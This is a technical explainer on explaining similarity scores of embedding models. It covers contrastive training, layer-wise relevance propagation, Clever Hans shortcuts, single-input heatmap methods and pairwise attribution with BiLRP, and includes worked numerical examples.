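# Explaining why an embedding model finds two inputs similar: attribution to pairs of features

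## What embedding models compute and what it means to explain a similarity score

An embedding model is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, so that inputs with something in common get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a single number, the similarity score, which does not show why the model finds the inputs similar. Two holiday photographs may get a high score because both show the same beach, or because the same camera printed a date in the corner of each. Attribution to pairs of features is a way to find out which. It splits the score into contributions, each belonging to a pair of parts, one from each input.

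### Encoders, embeddings and scores

An encoder is a network *f* that maps an input *x* to a vector *f(x)*, called the input's embedding. Unlike a classifier, an encoder has no output unit that stands for "cat" or "truck". Its output may have a couple of thousand coordinates, few of which a person can interpret individually. Embeddings are useful because of their positions relative to one another.

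Suppose an encoder gives each image an embedding with two coordinates, and sends image A to (3, 4) and image B to (4, 3). The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so A and B score 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. A third image C, with the embedding (−4, 3), scores 3×(−4) + 4×3 = 0 against A, so by this measure A resembles B but not C. The dot product also scales with the length of the vectors. If B's embedding were (8, 6), which points the same way but is twice as long, its score against A would double to 48. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths. A and B each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and it stays at 0.96 if B's length doubles. The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, and equals the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length one. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Text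 Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that the two measures correlate strongly in practice.

When both inputs are of the same kind, a Siamese encoder is usually used. It processes *x* and *x′* with the same weights, and the score is the dot product of *f(x)* and *f(x′)*. Inputs of different kinds, such as a photograph and a caption, need different networks. A dual encoder has one network for images and another for text, and both output vectors with the same number of coordinates. The networks have to be trained jointly to make those coordinates comparable, because the architectures don't ensure this.

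### Training without class labels

SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP are image encoders trained without class labels. Each learns from pairs of inputs that belong together. Each needs some protection against a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every input the same vector, so that all pairs match perfectly.

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, makes two distorted views of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For two views *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

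$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine, *z* is the vector for a view, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch. With 8,192 images, that means one correct partner and 16,382 wrong ones. The loss falls as a view moves closer to its partner than to the rest, which is why researchers call this contrastive training. The objective therefore rewards any feature that survives the distortions and tells one image from the others, whether or not it belongs to the main object. Chen and colleagues saw the consequences in their own experiments. With a single type of distortion the network could match views almost perfectly and still learn poor features. For cropping they suspected colour: two crops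 of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and a colour histogram alone is enough to tell images apart. Adding colour distortion takes that easy route away.

Barlow Twins starts from the same sort of distorted views but has no wrong partners. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute a table *C* of correlations across the batch, in which the entry *C<sub>ij</sub>* compares coordinate *i* for the first views with coordinate *j* for the second views. The loss is

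$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term pushes each coordinate to vary in the same way whichever distortion the image went through. The second pushes different coordinates to be uncorrelated, so that they do not repeat the same information, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zbontar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the resulting features for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 71.4% accuracy with the full loss, but accuracy fell to 57.3% without the second term and to 0.1%, which is chance, without the first. The objective therefore rewards features that are stable under cropping and recolouring and different from each other. Like SimCLR's objective, it makes no reference to what the picture shows.

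During training, both methods place a small extra network, called the projector or projection head, between the encoder and the loss. Later applications leave this network out, so the embeddings they use are the encoder's outputs rather than the projector outputs that the loss compared.

CLIP is a dual encoder trained on pairs of an image and the text that accompanied it on the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million such pairs. For a batch of *N* pairs, the training procedure computes the cosine of every image with every text, raises it for the *N* real pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* wrong ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion wrong pairings. The text takes the place of class labels but is much looser, since a caption may mention the animal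 in a photograph, the place, the photographer's mood or the brand on a van. The objective rewards encoding whatever in the image helps to pick out its own text from thousands of others. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, point out that lettering and faces are often useful for this.

### What people do with the scores

The most direct use is search, in which a system embeds every item in a collection once, embeds each query when it arrives, and ranks the items by their similarity to the query. Opitz and colleagues also list retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using the passages whose embeddings best match it. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, add clustering, anomaly detection and nearest-neighbour methods, which can label a new item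 by looking up the labels of the most similar stored items.

Embeddings are also used as inputs to classifiers. The usual procedure keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the embeddings. This takes little compute, needs few labels and works well. A linear classifier on SimCLR embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) whose weights were all trained with labels. Such a classifier still relies on a form of similarity, because it learns a weight vector for each class and takes the dot product of that vector with the embedding. CLIP can classify images without this training step. Radford and colleagues embed the names or descriptions of the classes with the text encoder and use the results as the weight vectors, so each image is assigned to the class whose text embedding is most similar to its own.

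### Attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation

Methods for explaining neural networks were developed mainly for classifiers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. The prediction must be a single number, so for a model with many classes it is the score of one chosen class. If the features are pixels, colouring each pixel by its contribution gives a heatmap. In a heatmap for the class "cat", strong positive values around the ears and whiskers mean that those pixels account for much of the "cat" score, while negative values mark pixels that counted against it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis. An attribution divides up a score according to some rule, and it predicts the effect of intervening on a feature only under further assumptions,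 which authors rarely state.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one such rule. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity of relevance and pass it backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. One layer is enough to see how. Take a unit *k* that multiplies the activations *a<sub>i</sub>* of its inputs by weights *w<sub>ik</sub>*, adds the products, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose the unit has already received relevance *R<sub>k</sub>* from above. Input *i* then gets

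$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

which is to say a share in proportion to what it contributed. Let three inputs have activations 2, 1 and 1 and weights 1, 3 and −1. Their contributions are 2, 3 and −1, the sum is 4, and the ReLU leaves it alone. If the unit holds relevance 1, the inputs receive 0.5, 0.75 and −0.25. The third share is negative because that input pulled the unit down. The shares add up to 1 again, and an input that feeds several units simply adds up what it gets from each of them.

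Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes. If the sum had been negative, the unit would have output zero and contributed nothing to the layer above, so it would have had no relevance to pass down.

Every layer preserves the total, so the values at the pixels add up to the score at the output. According to the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), this conservation property holds from layer to layer when there are no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each sum. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. Implementations therefore add a small stabilising constant to the denominator, or favour positive contributions over negative ones. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints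 rather than one algorithm, which allows such variations. "LRP" in a paper can therefore mean any of several rules, and the choice affects the heatmap.

An encoder has no class score for LRP to start from. A heatmap for a single coordinate of the embedding would tell a person very little, so the obvious number to explain is the similarity score, which depends on two inputs at once. Opitz and colleagues stress that the two embeddings interact by multiplication, so the score is not a sum of separate contributions from each input. Explaining it therefore requires an attribution matrix with a row for each feature of one input and a column for each feature of the other. Each cell holds the amount that its pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score. BiLRP, developed by Eberle and colleagues, extends LRP to compute this matrix.

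### Clever Hans

One reason to want explanations is that a model can be right for reasons that will not always hold. This is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering questions, including arithmetic, by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. The horse answered 98% of questions correctly when the questioner knew which number was on a card, but only 8% when nobody present knew. With large blinders on, he got 89% right if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. He was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the correct number.

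Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. LRP heatmaps for the neural network centred on the horse and rider. Those for the other model, an older type that uses Fisher vectors, centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags before. The researchers then ran a follow-up like Pfungst's. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from car to horse. A Clever Hans strategy is one that reaches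 a correct output through features irrelevant to the task. Many papers call this a "shortcut", and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the two terms as equivalent.

The horse classifier's flaw affected one classifier, but a flaw in an encoder can affect many systems, because a system built on frozen embeddings gets no other information about the input. If the encoder has dropped the markings that distinguish two species of fish, no classifier trained on its embeddings can recover them. If it gives a logo great weight, nearest-neighbour search will return pictures with the same logo, because it ranks images by the similarity score alone. A trained classifier can learn to discount the logo, but only if its training data include cases where the logo misleads. Often they do not, and the test data usually come from the same source, so they will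 not expose the problem either. Kauffmann and colleagues worry most that standard benchmarks miss the flaw, many downstream models inherit it, and the errors appear only after deployment. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from their institute, BIFOLD, calls widely reused encoders "a single point of failure" and gives the example of PubMedCLIP, a medical encoder that inherited CLIP's reliance on text in images.

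The definition is harder to apply at this level, because whether a match between two inputs counts as a shortcut depends on what the similarity score is for. "Irrelevant to the task" is clear enough for a horse classifier, but an encoder is used for tasks its makers never had in mind. Sensitivity to lettering is a fault when the task is to judge whether a lung is diseased, but it helps someone searching for photographs of a particular shop sign.

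## Deciding whether a heatmap on one input is enough

Drawing a heatmap for an encoder raises two separate problems. The encoder has no class score to explain, and a similarity score multiplies the two inputs' embeddings together. Several methods solve the first problem by choosing another number to explain. They don't solve the second, because they still give one value per feature of a single input.

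### Choosing a number to explain

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, contrast an encoder with a cancer model that has two outputs, the risk of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either output, or of the difference between them. The coordinates of an embedding offer no such choice. One way out would be to make a heatmap for every coordinate and add them up, weighting each by the coordinate's value for the input so that inactive coordinates drop out. For 2,000 coordinates that takes 2,000 heatmaps. But most attribution methods are linear in the function they explain, so the weighted sum of heatmaps equals a single heatmap for the function

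$$g_x(\tilde x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde x)=\langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle$$

The attribution method varies *x̃*, a copy of the input, and keeps *f(x)* fixed, so it explains the input's similarity to itself. In code, this "label-free" method is a small wrapper around the encoder, and any linear attribution method can run on it with its usual amount of compute. If that method's values normally add up to the model's output minus a baseline, the label-free values add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a baseline. This holds even for networks with bias terms, which break LRP's conservation property.

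Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, also compare an image with itself, but they do it by hiding parts of it. They make 3,000 masks, each from a random 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones that they enlarge smoothly to the size of the image. For each mask they embed the masked image and compute its cosine with the embedding of the intact image. The importance of a pixel is

$$\bar R_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h,\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n)$$

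where *s* is the cosine, *h* and *h̄<sub>n</sub>* are the intact and masked embeddings, and *M<sub>ij</sub>(n)* is the visibility of the pixel under mask *n*. A pixel gets a high value if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when the pixel is visible. The spread of the cosines also gives an uncertainty for each pixel. Wickstrøm and colleagues put the estimation error with 3,000 masks below 0.01 with 99% probability, but the bound they derive gives only about 0.03, and an error of 0.01 would take some 26,500 masks.

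RELAX suits questions about which parts of an input an encoder uses. One of its test photographs shows a bird in the foreground and a less conspicuous bird behind it. All three encoders relied on the bird in front. SwAV, which is self-supervised, and an encoder trained with labels also used the bird behind, while SimCLR made little use of it. In a small user study, 13 people picked their favourite heatmap for each of ten images, choosing among RELAX, a variant that removes uncertain pixels, gradient heatmaps and a random heatmap. RELAX and its variant received 108 of the 130 votes. The votes show which heatmaps people find natural, but they don't test whether the heatmaps are faithful to the encoder.

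Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, raise two objections to explaining an input's similarity to itself. Such an explanation can't address questions such as why an image resembles pictures of dogs. It can also give a feature credit merely because removing it pushes the embedding towards a region that no meaningful image occupies. In their method, COCOA, the user supplies a corpus, such as X-rays with an abnormality, and a foil, such as normal X-rays. COCOA then explains the image's mean cosine similarity to the corpus minus its mean cosine similarity to the foil.

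To test it, Lin and colleagues restored the pixels of a blurred image in order of importance and tracked the predicted probability of the corpus class. On bone and joint X-rays, with the same attribution method, the area under the resulting curve was 0.81 for COCOA and 0.63 for the label-free number. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the two scored about the same, at 0.39 and 0.40. The test somewhat favours COCOA, which has examples of the class to work from, but the X-ray result still shows that the choice of number to explain can matter as much as the choice of attribution method.

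Distance Explainer (Meijer and Bos, 2025, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*) compares an input with a specific second input, the reference, which it embeds once and keeps fixed. Meijer and Bos make 1,000 randomly masked copies of the first input, each with about half of the image visible, and rank the copies by their cosine distance from the reference. The heatmap is the sum of the masks in the top tenth of the ranking minus the sum of those in the bottom tenth. They rank the masks instead of weighting them by distance because the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so weighting would have treated all masks almost alike.

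The heatmap should change with the reference, and it does. In a photograph of a dog and a car, it highlighted whichever one the reference showed. When a bee was compared with a fly, the bee's wings increased the similarity and its stripes reduced it. The heatmap also depends on the mask settings. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", it highlighted the wheels when the masks left at most a tenth of the picture visible, and the body of the car when they left more.

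All these methods explain the dot product of *f(x)* with a fixed vector, apart from the scaling that cosine similarity adds. The vector is the input's own embedding for label-free explainability and RELAX, the reference's embedding for Distance Explainer, and the difference between two averages for COCOA. A linear classifier's score has the same form, which is why methods made for classifiers carry over easily.

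### What a fixed second input leaves out

The bee heatmap covers only the bee, so it doesn't show which part of the fly image accounts for the value of the bee's wings. It could be the fly's wings, as readers would naturally assume, but it could also be the fly's legs or the background behind it.

A linear encoder makes the loss exact. Let *f(x) = Wx* for some matrix *W*. Eberle and colleagues start from this case, in which the score is

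$$y=\langle Wx, Wx'\rangle=\sum_k\Big(\sum_i W_{ki}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'}W_{ki'}x'_{i'}\Big)=\sum_{i,i'}K_{ii'}\,x_i\,x'_{i'},\qquad K=W^\top W$$

Each term belongs to one feature of *x* and one feature of *x′*, so the values *K<sub>ii′</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x′<sub>i′</sub>* form the attribution matrix. Now hold *x′* fixed and compute a heatmap on *x* by gradient times input, which multiplies each feature by the derivative of the score with respect to it:

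$$x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{i'}K_{ii'}\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

The heatmap's value for feature *i* is the sum of row *i* of the attribution matrix. It shows how much feature *i* contributes in total, but not which features of *x′* it contributes with. Masking loses the same information, because setting the feature to zero and measuring the drop in the score gives the same number.

Suppose that each input has two features, the amount of dog and the amount of ball in a photograph, and that both photographs contain one of each, so *x = x′ = (1, 1)*. Consider three encoders with these matrices *K*:

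$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{selective}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{indiscriminate}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{strict}}$$

Because all the features equal 1, each *K* is also the attribution matrix. The entries of each matrix add up to 4, so all three encoders give a score of 4. Every row adds up to 2, so all three give the heatmap (2, 2). But they match features differently. The selective encoder matches dog with dog and ball with ball, the indiscriminate encoder matches everything with everything, and the strict encoder matches like with like and subtracts something for each mismatch. Negative values for mismatches also occur in practice. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, find that CLIP often gives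 a negative value to an object in the caption paired with a different object in the image.

Simple networks produce these matrices. For an input (*a*, *b*), the selective encoder can output (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), the indiscriminate one (*a* + *b*, 0), and the strict one (*a* + *b*, √2(*a* − *b*)). All three map (1, 1) to the embedding (2, 0), so the embeddings of that input do not distinguish the encoders either. But comparing a photograph of a dog alone with one of a ball alone gives a score of 0 with the selective encoder, 1 with the indiscriminate one and −1 with the strict one. A user who saw only the heatmaps would have no reason to expect these differences, but the three scores already appear in the attribution matrices, in the cell for dog and ball.

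A heatmap on the other photograph does not help, because it gives the column sums, which are again (2, 2). In general, row and column totals determine only a small part of a table. For an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, the two heatmaps have 226 values in total, while the matrix of patch-token pairs has 5,880.

Row sums can also hide a feature. Suppose the strict encoder compares the first photograph with one that contains three times as much ball as before, so *x′ = (1, 3)*. The dog in the first photograph now gains 3 from the other dog and loses 3 to the other ball. The heatmap is (0, 8), so the dog looks irrelevant even though it takes part in a real match. This error is more dangerous for someone checking an encoder for Clever Hans strategies, because they can easily take a blank area of a heatmap to mean that the encoder doesn't rely on anything there.

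Several heatmaps together can recover what one of them loses. Hiding the ball in the second photograph, so that *x′ = (1, 0)*, changes the heatmaps on the first photograph to (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1), the first columns of the three matrices. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, apply this idea to CLIP-type encoders. They recompute the image heatmap with different subsets of the caption's words masked, and credit each word with the average change it makes to each patch's value. This works for any heatmap method that can run on masked inputs. The result, however, is a pairwise explanation, with one value for each pair of word and patch.

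### Row sums in real networks

Real encoders are not linear, but the argument still holds in several forms. A network of ReLU layers without bias terms satisfies *f(x) = J(x)x*, where *J(x)* is the matrix of derivatives at *x*. The derivation above then holds with *K* replaced by *J(x)<sup>⊤</sup>J(x′)*, which gives the matrix that Eberle and colleagues call Hessian × Product. *K* now depends on the inputs, so the *K* computed for one pair of photographs no longer gives the score for another pair.

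Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, work with networks that average their last feature map over all image locations to get the embedding. They attribute the score with Shapley values, which give each part of an input its average effect on the score over all the ways of adding the parts one by one. With zeros standing in for masked locations and *n* locations per image, the pairwise value for location *p* of one image and *q* of the other is

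$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c x_{cp}\,y_{cq}$$

where *c* runs over the channels of the feature maps *x* and *y*. Adding this up over every *p* turns *x<sub>cp</sub>* into *n* times its average, and the result is exactly their formula for a heatmap on the other image. The relation is exact for the dot product. Cosine similarity breaks these closed forms, and Hamilton and colleagues then estimate the values by sampling.

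*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) proves a similar relation for integrated gradients, which averages a model's derivatives along a path from a reference input to the real one. Applying the method twice gives pairwise values, and summing these over one member of the pair gives the ordinary attributions. For image-text encoders, *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) shows how to collapse its mask-based pairwise explanation into a heatmap. Each token's score in the heatmap is its individual value plus a fixed fraction of every pairwise value that includes it.

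Summing each row of a pairwise matrix gives a heatmap for one input, but the matrix can't be recovered from the heatmap. The row sums agree with a separately computed heatmap only when both come from the same method. For example, the row sums of a gradient-based matrix may not match a heatmap from random masks, because the two methods define a feature's contribution differently.

### The case for a single heatmap

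Even if pairs contain everything that a heatmap does, one reason not to compute them every time is that they can take much more computation. A gradient-times-input heatmap takes one backward pass through the network. The full matrix takes one pass per embedding coordinate for each of the two inputs, which is 4,000 passes for 2,000 coordinates. But a heatmap saves this much only when compared with a matrix from the same family of methods. RELAX uses 3,000 masked images and Distance Explainer uses 1,000, and each masked image needs its own forward pass, so a heatmap from masks can take about as much computation as a matrix from gradients.

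The number of pairs is a harder limit. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and two such photographs have about 2.5 billion pairs. Nobody can look at that many values, so users of pairwise methods first merge pixels into patches and then show only the strongest pairs or the pairs for one selected region. These choices affect what the reader sees. By contrast, a heatmap lies on top of the image and needs little explanation. Even for an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, the explanation by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues has 25,425 interactions, because it also includes pairs within the image and within the caption. They suggest computing only the pairs between image and caption, or only those among the tokens with the highest individual values.

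Many questions are about one input, such as whether SimCLR uses the bird in the background, or which area of an X-ray makes it resemble the abnormal cases. A heatmap on one input can also explain some comparisons between search results. When Hamilton and colleagues explained why one picture of a guitar player matched another, the heatmap centred on the guitar. They then asked why the match ranked above the runner-up, which showed a guitar without a player. When they used the runner-up as the background against which the method measures contributions, the heatmap moved to the player, which answered the question without attribution to pairs of features.

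Hamilton and colleagues use attribution to pairs of features to compare two scenes of people playing with dogs in different arrangements. A heatmap would highlight the people and the dogs whether the encoder had matched dog with dog or responded to a general mixture of fur, grass and limbs.

### Which questions need pairs

Moving some relevance along a row of the attribution matrix, from one feature of the second input to another, leaves the row's total unchanged. In most cases, a heatmap is enough if such a move would not change the answer to the question. Otherwise, answering it requires attribution to pairs of features.

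| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Which parts of this image shape its embedding? | A heatmap for the image's similarity to itself |
| What makes this X-ray look more like the abnormal cases than the normal ones? | A heatmap for similarity to a corpus minus similarity to a foil |
| Which parts of this search result raise its score for my query? | A heatmap on the result, with the query held fixed |
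| Which part of the image goes with the word "dog" in the caption? | The pairs for that word, or two heatmaps, one with the word and one without it |
| Did the date stamps in two photographs match each other? | Pairs |
| Does the encoder subtract anything for objects that differ? | Pairs |

The heatmap also has to explain the similarity score between the two inputs. RELAX and label-free explainability don't use the second input, so even a sensible-looking heatmap from either method doesn't explain why two particular photographs got a high score. Explaining that score requires at least a heatmap computed with the other photograph held fixed.

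A heatmap on one input is a reasonable first step for checking a suspected shortcut. If the date stamp in one photograph has a high value, it contributes to the similarity score, and the pair attributions show whether that contribution comes from matching the stamp in the other photograph. If the value is near zero, the stamp may still have matched something in the other photograph while a mismatch elsewhere cancelled the effect, and only the pair attributions can rule that out.

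## Computing pairwise relevance by backward propagation: BiLRP

BiLRP computes the attribution matrix of a deep encoder by passing the similarity score backward through both copies of the encoder to pairs of input features. It extends Hessian × Product, a simpler method that relies on derivatives alone and gives noisy results in deep networks.

### Hessian × Product

Eberle and colleagues start with encoders for which *f(tx) = t f(x)* whenever *t* is positive, so that doubling every pixel value doubles every coordinate of the embedding. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a chosen point by a constant, plus terms for single features, plus terms for pairs of features, and so on. The point here is (*εx*, *εx′*) with *ε* close to zero, which for photographs means two almost black images. Both embeddings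 are then almost zero. The constant is a product of the two embeddings, and every single-feature term contains one of them, so all of these terms vanish. What remains is one term for each pair of features:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\Big(x_i\frac{\partial f_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)\Big(x'_{i'}\frac{\partial f_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}\Big)$$

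Here *y* is the score and *m* runs over the *h* coordinates of the embedding. The name comes from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The formula can use derivatives at the real inputs, even though the expansion was made near black images, because scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change the slopes of *f*. It doesn't require computing second derivatives, because each factor in brackets is a gradient-times-input heatmap for one embedding coordinate, which ordinary software for training networks can produce. The values add up exactly to the score.

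The weakness of Hessian × Product is its reliance on gradients. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a tiny change to the input can switch some units on or off and change the gradient abruptly. Eberle and colleagues cite earlier work on "shattered" gradients, which become larger, more variable and less informative with every added layer. Because Hessian × Product multiplies two gradients, one pair of pixels can get a large positive value while a neighbouring pair, which looks the same to a person, gets a large negative one. Checking the total doesn't reveal these errors, because they cancel and the matrix still adds up to the score.

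### Passing relevance from pair to pair

Ordinary LRP passes relevance from a unit to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. BiLRP does the same for pairs of units, with one unit from each copy of the encoder. At the top, a pair of matching coordinates starts with the product of their values. A pair of different coordinates starts with zero, since the dot product never multiplies them. Each layer then hands its relevance down by the rule

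$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{a_j\,a'_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{l,l'}a_l\,a'_{l'}\,\rho(w_{lk})\,\rho(w_{l'k'})}\,R_{kk'}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma w^+$$

where *a* and *a′* are the activations for the two inputs, *k* and *k′* are units in the upper layer, *j* and *j′* are units in the layer below, and *w*<sup>+</sup> is *w* if *w* is positive and zero otherwise. A pair (*j*, *j′*) receives relevance if it meets three conditions: both units are active, some pair of units above reacts to them jointly, and that upper pair is itself relevant to the score. The last condition keeps the explanation tied to the comparison. Two units may both respond strongly to grass, but they get nothing if no relevant pair further up depends on them.

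The constant *γ* ≥ 0 scales positive weights by a factor of 1 + *γ* and leaves negative weights unchanged. Its effect is clearest when contributions nearly cancel, as when a unit adds 2 and −1.9 to get 0.1. With *γ* = 0, the two inputs receive 20 and −19 times the unit's relevance. With *γ* = 1, the contributions count as 4 and −1.9, and these multiples shrink to about 1.9 and −0.9.

Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several activations, use a version of the rule that sends all the relevance of a pair to the two activations that were kept, one from each input.

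### A worked example

Take an encoder with two input features and two output units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$$

The input *x* = (1, 1) has the embedding (2, 1), and *x′* = (2, 1) has the embedding (3, 3). The score is 2×3 + 1×3 = 9. The pair of *h*<sub>1</sub> units contributes 6 and the pair of *h*<sub>2</sub> units contributes 3.

Start with *γ* = 0. The features contribute 1 and 1 to *h*<sub>1</sub> for the input *x*, and 2 and 1 for *x′*. Multiplying every contribution on one side by every contribution on the other gives a matrix that already adds up to 6. For *h*<sub>2</sub> the contributions are 2 and −1 for *x*, and 4 and −1 for *x′*, and their products add up to 3. The attribution matrix is the sum of the two:

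$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}8&-2\\-4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&-1\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Rows belong to the features of *x* and columns to those of *x′*. Now set *γ* = 1. Both weights of *h*<sub>1</sub> are positive, so they double together and the shares stay as they were. In *h*<sub>2</sub> only the weight 2 doubles. The contributions become 4 and −1 for *x*, and 8 and −1 for *x′*. Their products add up to 21, so BiLRP scales them by 3/21 to hand down the 3 that this pair holds:

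$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{3}{21}\begin{pmatrix}32&-4\\-8&1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}6.57&0.43\\0.86&1.14\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices sum to 9, but the two off-diagonal cells change sign from one to the other. Deleting features tests how reliable each matrix is. Setting the second feature of *x* to zero leaves the score at 9, which matches the second row's total of 0 in the *γ* = 0 matrix but not its total of 2 in the *γ* = 1 matrix. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the score by 6, which is closer to the first row's total of 7 for *γ* = 1 than to its total of 9 for *γ* = 0. The *γ* = 0 total is too high because *h*<sub>2</sub> switches off on the way to zero, and the gradient at the original input does not reflect that change.

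An encoder this small has no gradient noise for *γ* to remove. On a small network trained to count matching digits, where the right answer was known, Eberle and colleagues got the best matrices with a small but non-zero *γ*. The change of sign still matters for finding out whether an encoder subtracts something for objects that differ. A larger *γ* favours positive contributions, so a matrix without negative cells may reflect the choice of *γ* and not the encoder. Repeating the computation with a smaller *γ* can help check this.

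### Deriving the rule by deep Taylor decomposition

The rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that expands the network one layer at a time instead of all at once. The true relevance of a pair of units depends on every layer above them, which makes it too complicated to expand directly. The derivation replaces it with a simpler function of the activations just below, called a relevance model:

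$$\hat R_{kk'}=\Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)^{+}\Big(\sum_{j'}a'_{j'}w_{j'k'}\Big)^{+}c_{kk'}$$

The brackets are the activations of the two units, and the constant *c<sub>kk′</sub>* makes the model match the true relevance at the actual inputs. The expansion is around a root point, where both units are exactly at the threshold below which the ReLU outputs zero. Both brackets are zero there, so the constant term and the single-feature terms vanish, as they did near the black images, and only terms for pairs remain.

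Many points satisfy this requirement. BiLRP finds one by shrinking all activations towards zero until the unit reaches its threshold, with positively weighted activations shrinking 1 + *γ* times as fast as the rest. Each activation's contribution is the amount it shrank multiplied by its weight. For *h*<sub>2</sub> and the input (1, 1), setting *γ* = 0 shrinks both features at the same rate, so the unit reaches its threshold only at (0, 0) and the contributions are 2 and −1. With *γ* = 1, the unit reaches its threshold at (1/3, 2/3), since 2×1/3 − 2/3 = 0. The features have shrunk by 2/3 and 1/3, so the contributions are 4/3 and −1/3, in the same ratio of 4 to −1 as in the worked example. Using a larger *γ* therefore means comparing the activations with a reference point closer to them than all zeros.

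The derivation approximates *c<sub>kk′</sub>* as constant while the activations change. This is exact at the top layer, where *c* is 1 for matching coordinates and 0 for all others, but in lower layers *c* depends on the activations. Eberle and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak because each activation enters only through sums over many of them, but they do not bound the resulting error. The derivation explains why the rule has this form, but experiments are needed to test whether the matrices are faithful to a particular encoder.

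### Replacing pairs of units with pairs of heatmaps

The pair rule cannot feasibly be run as written on a large network because there are too many pairs of activations. For an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the first layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier that Eberle and colleagues use as an encoder, has about a million activations, which makes about 1.1 trillion pairs.

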